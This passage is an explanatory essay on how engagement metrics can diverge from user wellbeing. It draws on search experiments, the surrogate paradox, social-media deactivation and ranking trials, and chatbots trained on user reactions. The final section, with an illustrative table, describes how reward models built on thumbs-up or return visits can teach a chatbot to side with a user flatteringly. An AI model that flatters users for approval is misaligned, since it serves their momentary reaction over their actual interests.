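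Engagement can fall for harmless reasons outside search too. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page in which links opened in a new browser tab. Home page loads fell by 7.8% because readers no longer had to reload the page to get back to it, not because they had lost interest.

### A model of repeated relief

A simple model shows how far this can go when a need keeps returning. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. The need of the woman in the new city for company grows by 10 units a week. She opens the app whenever the feeling becomes uncomfortable, and each visit removes *r* units. Her use is steady when the visits remove as much as a week adds:

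visits per week = 10 / r

She visits twice a week if r is 5 and 20 times if r is 0.5. The worse app gets ten times the engagement, and a company that doubled the relief per visit would see her visits halve. Both apps remove 10 units of loneliness a week, so she is no lonelier with the worse one, but at 15 minutes a visit she spends five hours a week on it instead of half an hour.

The model so far assumes that she keeps using the app however little it helps, but people tend to leave things that don't relieve them. The next table includes this tendency. It shows what happens to 100 users of an app with r = 5 when the company lowers r, both when they have few alternatives and when they have good ones.

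| Relief per visit (r) | Weekly visits by each person who stays | Few alternatives: users who stay | Total weekly visits | Good alternatives: users who stay | Total weekly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 90 | 360 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 700 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 |

Total visits rise if the fraction of users who stay is larger than the fraction of relief that remains. For example, if the company halves r, it gains visits as long as more than half of its users stay. Searchers can usually tell when results are poor and can easily switch to a rival, so Kohavi and colleagues could expect Bing to lose users eventually if its results were poor.

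Timing also matters, because extra visits show up at once and users leave gradually. Suppose that halving r immediately doubles everyone's visits, and that 5% of the remaining users leave each week. Total visits would stay above their old level for 13 weeks. A team that judged a two-week experiment by visits would therefore choose the worse app, just as Bing's team would have chosen the buggy version if it had judged by queries. One response is to look for early signs that users are leaving. Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues (2015), at the Russian search company Yandex, proposed a metric based on the predicted chance that a user switched to another search engine during a session, with a high chance taken as a sign that the session failed.

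### Relief that leaves the underlying state alone

The two forces work against each other only as long as the user can feel the difference between a good visit and a bad one. If the visits relieve only her feeling of loneliness, her underlying state stays the same. Her need grows by 10 units a week because she has few friends nearby. With r at 5, two visits a week offset that growth, but she can keep visiting for years and still have few friends nearby. Each visit seems to her to work, so she has no particular reason to leave.

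Something that improved her underlying state would slow the growth of the need itself. If she joined a choir and made friends there, her need might grow by 2 units a week. She would open the app about once every two and a half weeks, and her engagement would fall by 80%. If evenings on the app instead replaced evenings with people she knew, the growth might rise to 15 units a week. She would visit three times a week, and each visit would feel as good as before.

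In this last case, sessions per user rises by half while she gets lonelier, so the criterion that worked for Bing gives the wrong answer. It works for Bing because a search engine has little influence over how often someone needs to know a train time. But an app that people use for company may well influence how much company they have. Instagram also judges changes by sessions, and it can't assume that an extra session comes from a rival. The extra session could mean that the app has become more useful, that each visit now helps less, or that its users are lonelier.

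Even Bing's criterion has a weakness of this kind, though probably a small one. If a searcher gives up in the afternoon and tries the same question again after dinner, Bing counts a second session because more than 30 minutes have passed.

### Wanting without liking

In the model, she comes back because the visits give her some relief. People may also come back to something that no longer gives them much. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that the brain handles *wanting*, the drive to seek an experience, separately from *liking*, the pleasure it gives. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews how the idea has held up as an explanation of addiction.

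In this account, when something gives pleasure, the cues that came before it, such as the smell of food, start to trigger wanting. They draw attention and prompt people to act, which is useful because it gets people to eat. Wanting, unlike liking, depends on the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge hold that in some vulnerable people, drugs make this system lastingly oversensitive. The cues then trigger stronger and stronger wanting, while the drug gives no more pleasure than before. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who describe the systems behind wanting as "large and robust" and those behind liking as "smaller and fragile".

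They use "wanting" narrowly, to mean an urge set off by a cue. A person can have this urge while sincerely wishing she didn't. In ordinary use, the word also covers considered desires, such as wanting to learn Italian.

If notifications had this effect on someone, her visits would depend on how many notifications she received and how strongly they pulled her, and hardly at all on her need or how well the app met it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the number of visits is a more reliable signal than their length, because the deliberate part of a user decides whether to open the app and an impulsive part only keeps her there. If an urge could also make her open the app, the number of visits would be as unreliable as their length.

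It is unclear how often this happens with apps. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, and that addiction is the most prominent exception. Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs and discuss its role in behavioural addictions as a possibility. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* adds that most people who use recreational drugs, or do other potentially addictive things, never develop a serious problem. So checking an app thirty times a day doesn't show that someone has stopped enjoying it. Researchers would have to ask the person repeatedly how much they want to use the app and how much they enjoyed it, and see whether wanting rises while enjoyment stays flat or falls. One trial has done this with an AI model.

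### Social snacking

People can also return to something that gives them real comfort but no lasting benefit. In 2005 the psychologists Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles described *social snacking*, the small things people do to feel connected when they can't be with anyone, such as looking at photographs of friends, rereading old messages or thinking about someone they love. These habits are like snacks, which ease hunger until the next meal but aren't enough to live well on.

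The woman is snacking when she looks at her former colleague's photograph at eleven at night. This is sensible, since he is probably asleep. If the photograph gets her through the evening and she rings him on Saturday, the snack has served its purpose, and it may even have reminded her to ring. But if the photograph relieves just enough of her loneliness that she never rings, it has become what Max-Neef would call a pseudo-satisfier.

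Unlike wanting without liking, this idea predicts that a snacker enjoys her visits and feels better after them, so asking her about them wouldn't reveal a problem. A study would need to measure her contact with other people over the following weeks. The idea also predicts that the same feature will affect people differently. Someone with friends to see at the weekend can snack all week with little harm, but someone with nobody to see has only the snack and will probably use the app more. A company that learned from its most active users could therefore end up designing for the people whose need its app meets least.

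### Do dating apps profit from failed matches?

Dating apps seem to be the clearest case of a business that loses customers whenever it succeeds, because couples who fall in love stop paying. In 2024, a group of users sued Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, claiming that it designs its apps to keep people paying and swiping when they had hoped to find a partner. Match, which advertises Hinge as "designed to be deleted", called the lawsuit ridiculous. It said that its business doesn't depend on advertising or engagement metrics, and that it tries to get people on dates and off its apps.

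An example shows when the charge would make sense. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and leave only when they find a partner. If 5% of them find one each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If better matching raises the rate to 10%, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $200, so the company needs twice as many new subscribers to earn the same amount.

But people also leave because they are fed up. Suppose that with the worse matching another 10% give up each month, so 15% leave in total and the average subscriber pays about $133. If better matching doubles the monthly successes to 10% and halves the number who give up to 5%, 15% still leave each month and the company earns the same from each subscriber. Two in three leavers have now found a partner, up from one in three, and the company earns more if they recommend it to single friends who then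 subscribe. So the incentive to match people badly depends on how quickly disappointed users give up and how many new subscribers successful couples bring in.

The strongest evidence in defence of dating services is that many people find partners online. Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen estimated in *Disintermediating Your Friends* (2019) that 39% of heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online. That would be hard to explain if dating services mostly prevented matches. But the figure includes couples who met online in other ways, and it doesn't show that the services make as many matches as they could.

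In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused Match of using fake admirers to sell subscriptions. People without a subscription to Match.com received messages saying that someone was interested in them, and had to subscribe to find out who. The agency said Match already suspected that many of the accounts behind these messages were fraudulent. Match denied wrongdoing, and a judge later dismissed that part of the case because the law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If the accusation was right, Match made money from contacts that could never have led to a match. But selling a subscription with a false promise is different from degrading the matches of people who already subscribe.

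Companies plausibly have the incentive that the broader charge describes, but no one has proven that they act on it. Evidence that a company rejected a better matching method because an internal experiment showed it reduced revenue could settle the question. Many matches fail simply because people are choosy and attraction is hard to predict.

### When improving a measure worsens the outcome

A company could answer most of this by pointing out that its metric predicts satisfaction, and it may have years of data showing that users who return more often are happier. A well-known example from medicine shows why this isn't enough. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

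The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It randomised only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats, so by the usual measure the treatment was working for them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports. Most of the difference came from deaths caused by irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. There were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

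Statisticians call a measure that stands in for the outcome a *surrogate*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its example of the *surrogate paradox*. Let A be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for those who don't, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. E stands for an average. The paradox occurs when all of the following are true:

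- E[S | A = 1] > E[S | A = 0], so the treatment improves the surrogate.
- S and Y are positively associated, so people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
- E[Y | A = 1] < E[Y | A = 0], so the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The simplest cause is a harm that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a treatment raises S by *a*, each unit of S adds *b* to the outcome, and the treatment also changes the outcome directly by *d*. Its total effect is ab + d, which is negative whenever the direct harm is larger than ab. For example, a redesign might bring the woman back three more times a week, with each visit improving her week by 0.2 points. If the redesign also replaces an evening with friends that would have improved her week by 1 point, the total effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds that when the direct harm grows in proportion to the benefit, a larger improvement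 in the surrogate may bring no benefit.

The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. Sociable people open a messaging app often and are less lonely because they have friends. More notifications would increase their visits without giving them more friends. If the notifications also disturbed their sleep, the net effect would be harmful. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's criteria, a widely used set of tests for surrogates, don't account for such common causes, so a surrogate can pass them and still mislead.

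The paradox can occur without any direct harm or common cause if the treatment raises the surrogate for people who don't benefit from it and lowers it for people who do. Suppose a redesign leads 90 users to make one more visit each, which makes no difference to them, and 10 users to make two fewer visits each, when each lost visit would have given them one point of benefit. Total visits rise by 70, but the users as a group lose 20 points.

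Three conditions together are enough to rule the paradox out in a randomised experiment:

1. Among people with the same value of S, those who got the treatment do at least as well on average as those who didn't.
2. Among people who didn't get the treatment, those with a higher S do at least as well on average as those with a lower one.
3. For every value of S, the treatment leaves at least as many people above it as there would otherwise have been.

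The second and third conditions ensure that moving untreated people to the values of S that the treatment produces can't lower their average outcome. The first ensures that adding the treatment's other effects can't lower it either.

A company can check the third condition from its usage data. The first is much harder to check because the company must measure the outcome itself in both groups, and it would then already know whether the change helped. A surrogate is useful in practice because it can be reused. A company can measure the outcome in some experiments, check whether the surrogate correctly predicted the direction of the effect, and, if so, rely on it for similar changes.

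Even at Microsoft, it isn't clear how similar they have to be. Hwang and colleagues used their judges' decisions to build an automatic measure of successful sessions, then compared it with sessions per user in 12 experiments. In seven experiments on the ranking or presentation of results, the two metrics agreed six times, and the new measure showed no clear change in the other. In five experiments on other changes, such as the interface or advertising, the metrics agreed once and disagreed once, and the new measure showed no clear change in the other three. Hwang and colleagues treated sessions per user as the standard, so their comparison can't show which metric was right when the two disagreed.

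## Does leaving social media, or ranking it differently, make people better off?

The most direct way to learn whether a service helps people is to randomly change their access to it and ask how they are some weeks later. Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on social media, which public debate often conflates. In a *deactivation experiment*, randomly chosen users stop using a service and researchers compare them with users who don't. This measures the effect of the whole service, including friends' photographs, groups and event invitations. In a *ranking experiment*, everyone keeps the service, but some people see different posts, or the same posts in a different order, to measure the effect of the ranking.

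Deactivation experiments and ranking experiments can give opposite answers. Suppose an evening on an app makes the week of the woman in the new city 2 points better, but would make it 5 points better if the app showed her friends' posts in date order. A deactivation experiment would show that the app is good for her, and a ranking experiment would show that its ranking leaves her 3 points worse off than date order would. The app might also keep her at home whatever the order of the posts, in which case a better ranking would hardly help.

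### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective wellbeing, measured by an index of survey answers, rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.)

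When the payments to stay off Facebook ended, many participants kept using it less than before. They also asked for less money to give it up again, which Allcott and colleagues take as a sign that the usual valuations overstate what users gain. Aral and colleagues' valuation of Facebook at $101 a month comes from people who mostly had not tried a month without it.

Two members of that team later led *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers recruited people who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off that platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the study measures the effect of five extra weeks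 away. At the start and the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Change in daily time on the platform's own phone app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
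| Change in daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No clear change |

The researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to account for participants who broke the agreement, so the improvements apply to people who stayed away. Without this scaling, the difference for Facebook would be about 0.052.

These effects are small. The Facebook result would move a person from the middle of the range, with 50% of people below her, to a point with 52.4% below her. Allcott and colleagues compare the results with a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which found an average benefit of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook produced about 22% of that benefit, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

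The Instagram result is also less certain. On its own, it would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). But the team tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, so a few were likely to look significant by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance, while the Facebook result passed easily.

Leaving Facebook seemed to benefit mainly people over 35. Among those who left Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved most, by 0.111 standard deviations, and the estimate for every other group was less than half as large. This fits the widespread worry about Instagram and young women. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

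Heavier users didn't clearly gain more from leaving, which is surprising if time on the app causes the harm. People who started out feeling worse didn't clearly gain more either, although such people did in the 2020 study.

According to phone-use records, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and Twitter. The small effect of leaving Instagram, if it is real, therefore comes from the difference between Instagram and the apps that replaced it. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the saved time on other apps, which left 9 minutes a day for everything else. The 2020 study found a larger move to offline life, but it relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time.

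### What the smaller trials add

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average benefit, weighted by precision, was 0.11 standard deviations, nearly twice the new Facebook estimate. Individual results ranged from 0.02 in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in a trial with 140. Trials this small are very imprecise, and journals may be more willing to publish striking results, so the larger Facebook study probably gives a better estimate of the typical effect.

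Other reviews have used different inclusion criteria. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, pooled ten trials with 4,674 participants and found no significant average effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. This doesn't rule out an average benefit of about 0.05, because ten modest trials could easily miss an effect of that size. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, began their own meta-analysis of randomised trials because the existing results were so mixed.

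Trial quality is also a problem. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a systematic review, covers 23 studies of attempts to change people's use. Nine found an improvement in wellbeing, but the reviewers rated 22 as low quality. Five of the six studies that used some form of therapy, such as teaching people to reflect on how social media affected their mood, reported an improvement. The reviewers suspect that simply taking the app away helps less, because therapy also gives people goals and something to do instead.

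Some fairly long trials found no effect on wellbeing. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes one that assigned people to between one and four weeks without social media and found no effect on their daily ratings of wellbeing, loneliness or the quality of their day. In another, participants limited themselves to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks, and neither their wellbeing nor their academic success changed.

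Correlations can't settle whether leaving social media makes people better off, although researchers have published hundreds of them. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard correlational methods to the participants in their own experiment, comparing heavy users with light ones and following the same people over time. The results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes showed an effect in the opposite direction.

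### What a few weeks away can't show

Participants in a deactivation experiment know whether they have quit, so those who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that a control group told to carry on as usual does little to rule this out. In the 2025 study, the control group also quit for a week, so both groups thought they were in a study about quitting. This should reduce the problem, but people who quit for six weeks may still expect more benefit than those who quit for one. The six-week group was also offered $125 more, which may have improved some participants' mood.

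Volunteers may not resemble other users. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook study, and fewer than 1% took part. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's users in race, education, politics and use of the platform, but they couldn't correct for traits they hadn't measured. People who couldn't imagine six weeks without Facebook probably wouldn't have signed up for $150, and they might have gained or lost the most from leaving.

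A few weeks may also be too short. Habits can change in that time, but friendships usually take longer to form. If the woman deletes the app in September and joins a choir, she may know only a few names by November.

The experiments also test only what happens when some people leave social media while everyone else stays. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that teams, workplaces and volunteer groups often expect their members to be on social media, so a person who leaves may miss news of her offline community. If her choir announces rehearsals only on Facebook, she could lose the company that was supposed to replace Facebook. Bursztyn and colleagues warned about this kind of individual comparison, and the effect of everyone leaving could be quite different.

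One natural experiment comes closer to that case. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so whole campuses gained access at once. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered dates to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 40% more than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, though the estimate covers only students. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time, so if the estimate is right, an engagement-ranked feed can't have caused the harm.

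### How much use comes from poor self-control

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction implies that people won't want limits on their own use. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American Android users installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits that took effect the next day, so people could restrict their use in advance.

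This option reduced app use by 16% over 12 weeks, even though it was voluntary. The researchers also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. These participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then built a model in which use on any day depends on habit and on poor self-control, meaning giving in to a temptation that the person would not have endorsed in advance. They estimated the strength of each from the experiment and calculated that people would use the apps 31% less if they felt no such temptation.

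The 16% was measured directly, while the 31% depends on the model. The true share could plausibly be higher than 16%, because participants seemed only partly aware of their self-control problems, and people don't set limits on a problem they haven't noticed. Both figures are evidence that some use doesn't reflect what people want. But most of the time people spend would remain even without temptation, so they don't stay only because they can't stop.

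The estimate doesn't show how much of the use meets a need. The woman may fully endorse an hour of videos that leaves her as lonely as before, and she might call ten minutes with her colleague's holiday photographs a lapse even though they prompted her to ring him.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Researchers have to hold the rest of the service constant to see what optimising for engagement does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to copy the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order for how each one made them feel and whether they wanted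 to see tweets like it.

The next table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets compared with the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Reader's response | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Felt angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Felt sad | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Felt anxious | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Felt happy | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

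Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked. On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", their average answer about whether they wanted the tweets rose from 0.51 to 0.53, but for political tweets it fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though it barely increased how much they said they wanted the tweets overall.

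Milli and colleagues expected the engagement ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back, and people presumably return to what makes them feel good. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. The ranking increased all four emotions in readers. It also showed them tweets whose authors were much angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 for political tweets) and worsened their opinion of their political opponents.

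The researchers next simulated a ranking by stated preference, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets left readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious, and contained less hostility between political camps.

The improvement had a drawback. The new list was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before, because readers did not want fewer of them. The list also did not clearly change how readers felt about either side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this, so the drawback may not be inevitable.

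A real platform would probably do worse than the simulation, which used each person's actual answers, because it would have to predict the answers for thousands of posts that nobody has rated. But it could also choose from far more than twenty posts, and it might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The audit also covers the ranking Twitter used in early 2023, which X has since changed.

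### Chronological feeds

An audit records people's reactions to single posts, so researchers have to change people's feeds for longer to learn whether a ranking affects them over time. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The study came from the same research partnership with Meta as the 2025 deactivation study.

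People spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

The trial confirms that engagement ranking raises engagement. Switching to date order doesn't solve the problem, since it brought in more untrustworthy content. But the researchers were studying politics, so we can't tell from the results whether people who spent less time on the platforms slept more, saw more of their friends or missed anything they cared about.

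A more recent trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on how people felt about the opposing party.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

Chronological order is a crude alternative to ranking by engagement, because it favours whoever posted last. Researchers can now test other rankings without a platform's permission, using browser extensions that rearrange a person's feed as it loads. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language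 model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved those posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues tested more rankings over a much longer period. They held a competition for new rankings, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. For up to six months from September 2024, 9,386 Americans used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of these five:

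- The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, threats and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that went against party stereotypes, for example a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
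- The fifth added news from 95 reliable sources, matched to each person's interests.

Taken together, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties (by 0.027 standard deviations) and raised trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

The rise in time spent on X is small, about 19 seconds a day, but it is evidence against the common assumption that X's ranking was already the best possible one for holding people's attention. If that were true, any change should have reduced the time they spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't always claim that a socially better feed would lose it business.

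However, people using the re-ranked feeds rated their recent experiences on social media slightly worse than the control group did, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across four questions. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they note that news can be upsetting and that these rankings may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that moved compassionate posts up and insults down reduced hostility without a significant decline in how people rated their experiences.

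The same set of changes made people spend a little longer on X and report slightly worse experiences of social media. The pooled survey result doesn't separate the platforms, so people may have disliked the changes on Facebook and enjoyed them on X. The results therefore don't establish that engagement rose because the product got worse, as it did in the Bing experiment.

The researchers also found no effect on wellbeing, which they measured with the WHO-5 index. It asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had days full of things that interest them. The result makes a large effect of these particular rankings unlikely, but it doesn't show that ranking is unimportant. The extension changed feeds only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey. A platform that adopted one of the rankings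 for everyone would also change what creators post, as Immorlica and colleagues' model predicts. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the research team, gives this as one reason to expect larger effects.

### Company, knowledge and rest

Most of these experiments measured moods or political attitudes, which matter but aren't why the woman opened the app. The 2025 deactivation study measured how happy, depressed and anxious people said they had been over four weeks, which is a better guide to a lasting condition than a rating taken straight after a session. But it didn't measure loneliness, and the woman could feel less anxious after six weeks away while still having nobody to call.

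The evidence on company is thin and mixed. People who left Facebook in 2018 reported more time with family and friends. People who left Instagram in the later study spent no less time on their phones, so any improvement in their mood can't have come from spending more time with friends offline. The trial of up to four weeks without social media found no change in loneliness. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* describes a trial by Vally and D'Souza in which loneliness rose while people abstained. If social media is a social snack, loneliness should rise at first, because people lose the snack at once and need time to find fuller company. Loneliness should also rise if social media gives people real company. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a trial that follows people for months.

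The results are clearer on knowledge. People who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, which is a loss for anyone who uses it to stay informed. A ranking that filled up to 15% of a feed with reliable reporting had no significant effect on what people knew, though they presumably saw more of it. A platform that used views of news articles to measure how well informed its users were would have counted that ranking as a success.

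Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring need, because they had planned to report "meaningful connections" on the platforms as a separate outcome. They later merged it with measures of people's other experiences, since all the questions came from the same survey. The combined score fell slightly, but we can't tell from it whether people had fewer meaningful connections or just saw more posts they disliked. The WHO-5 index has a similar limitation, because it includes a question about waking up rested, but the other four answers could mask a change in sleep.

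Averaging results over all users can also hide benefits to a minority. When Milli and colleagues asked participants their main reason for using Twitter, 49% said entertainment, 36% said staying informed and only 7% said keeping connected to other people. If a ranking made that 7% much less lonely and did nothing for the rest, a trial that averaged loneliness over everyone would probably miss the effect. Researchers would have to ask people before the trial why they use the platform, then measure the matching outcome, such as loneliness in those who came for company and knowledge in those who came for news.

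## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on approval and return visits?

The ranking experiments mostly rearranged posts that other people had written, but a chatbot's developer can influence the wording of every reply. Training on users' reactions may therefore affect whether the chatbot sides with the woman in the new city when she describes a quarrel, or lets her end the conversation when she says she is tired.

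### How a reaction becomes a reply

A company starts with a language model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores combine several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights of these signals affect how the chatbot behaves, much as the weights in X's formula affect what appears in a feed.

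People can't rate every practice reply, so companies often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how they would react:

score = estimated probability of a good reaction, given the reply and the conversation so far

A company can score a chatbot's replies by how likely they are to get a good reaction, such as a thumbs-up, another message or a return visit. It can then train the chatbot on these scores. Alternatively, it can leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies each time and send the highest-scoring one. It can also compare several versions of the chatbot and keep the one that gets the best reactions.

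Suppose the woman sends her former colleague an angry message because he forgot her birthday, then asks the chatbot whether she was right. The numbers below are invented.

| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up that night | Chance that the two have made up a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her she was right | 80% | 30% |
| Suggests asking him what happened | 60% | 60% |

Training on thumbs-up ratings would teach the chatbot to tell the user she was right. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because it would only measure approval more precisely. She rates the reply before she goes to bed, and the company can't see what happens with her colleague days later.

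### Training for longer chats and return visits

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built a reward model from users' behaviour alone. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Under a second rule, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

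Chai tested three reward models for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared them with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in the share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

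These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

Training the reward model to predict longer conversations lengthened conversations most but improved *retention* least, meaning whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. This may be because people press the button only when they judge a reply to be bad, whereas they may send another message for many reasons, including to correct the chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict among users of an older chatbot, Zo. Those who had the longest conversations returned for fewer conversations. The Zo finding is only a correlation, but both results support Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to look at visits as well as session length.

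Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. They consider entertainment the purpose of a social chatbot, and if a user wants a good story, still using the app after a month is reasonable evidence that she is getting one. It is weaker evidence that a user who came for a friend is getting what she wanted. The chatbot was also small and old by today's standards, so the study's method is more useful than its exact numbers.

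Meta has since used a prediction of return visits to choose between versions of an assistant. A live test takes seven days, and the company has more versions to compare than it can test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 prompts, and the model scores the answers. The researchers use the scores to decide which saved versions and standing instructions to test live, but don't train the assistant on them.

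On its own, the score was a poor guide even to engagement. The researchers checked it against 113 comparisons from eight live experiments. It predicted a clear change in 72 of them, and got the direction right in 24 and wrong in 31. In the other 17, the live test showed no clear change. A version that combined the score with other information, such as whether the candidate model was more capable than the one it would replace, made 75 predictions, of which 58 were right and none predicted the wrong direction.

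Most of that improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability. When the two models were equally capable, as they usually are when Meta uses the score to make decisions, the combined score was not clearly better than the simple one. The researchers can't tell whether the original errors came from the six-hour measure or from a model that was inaccurate on unfamiliar replies.

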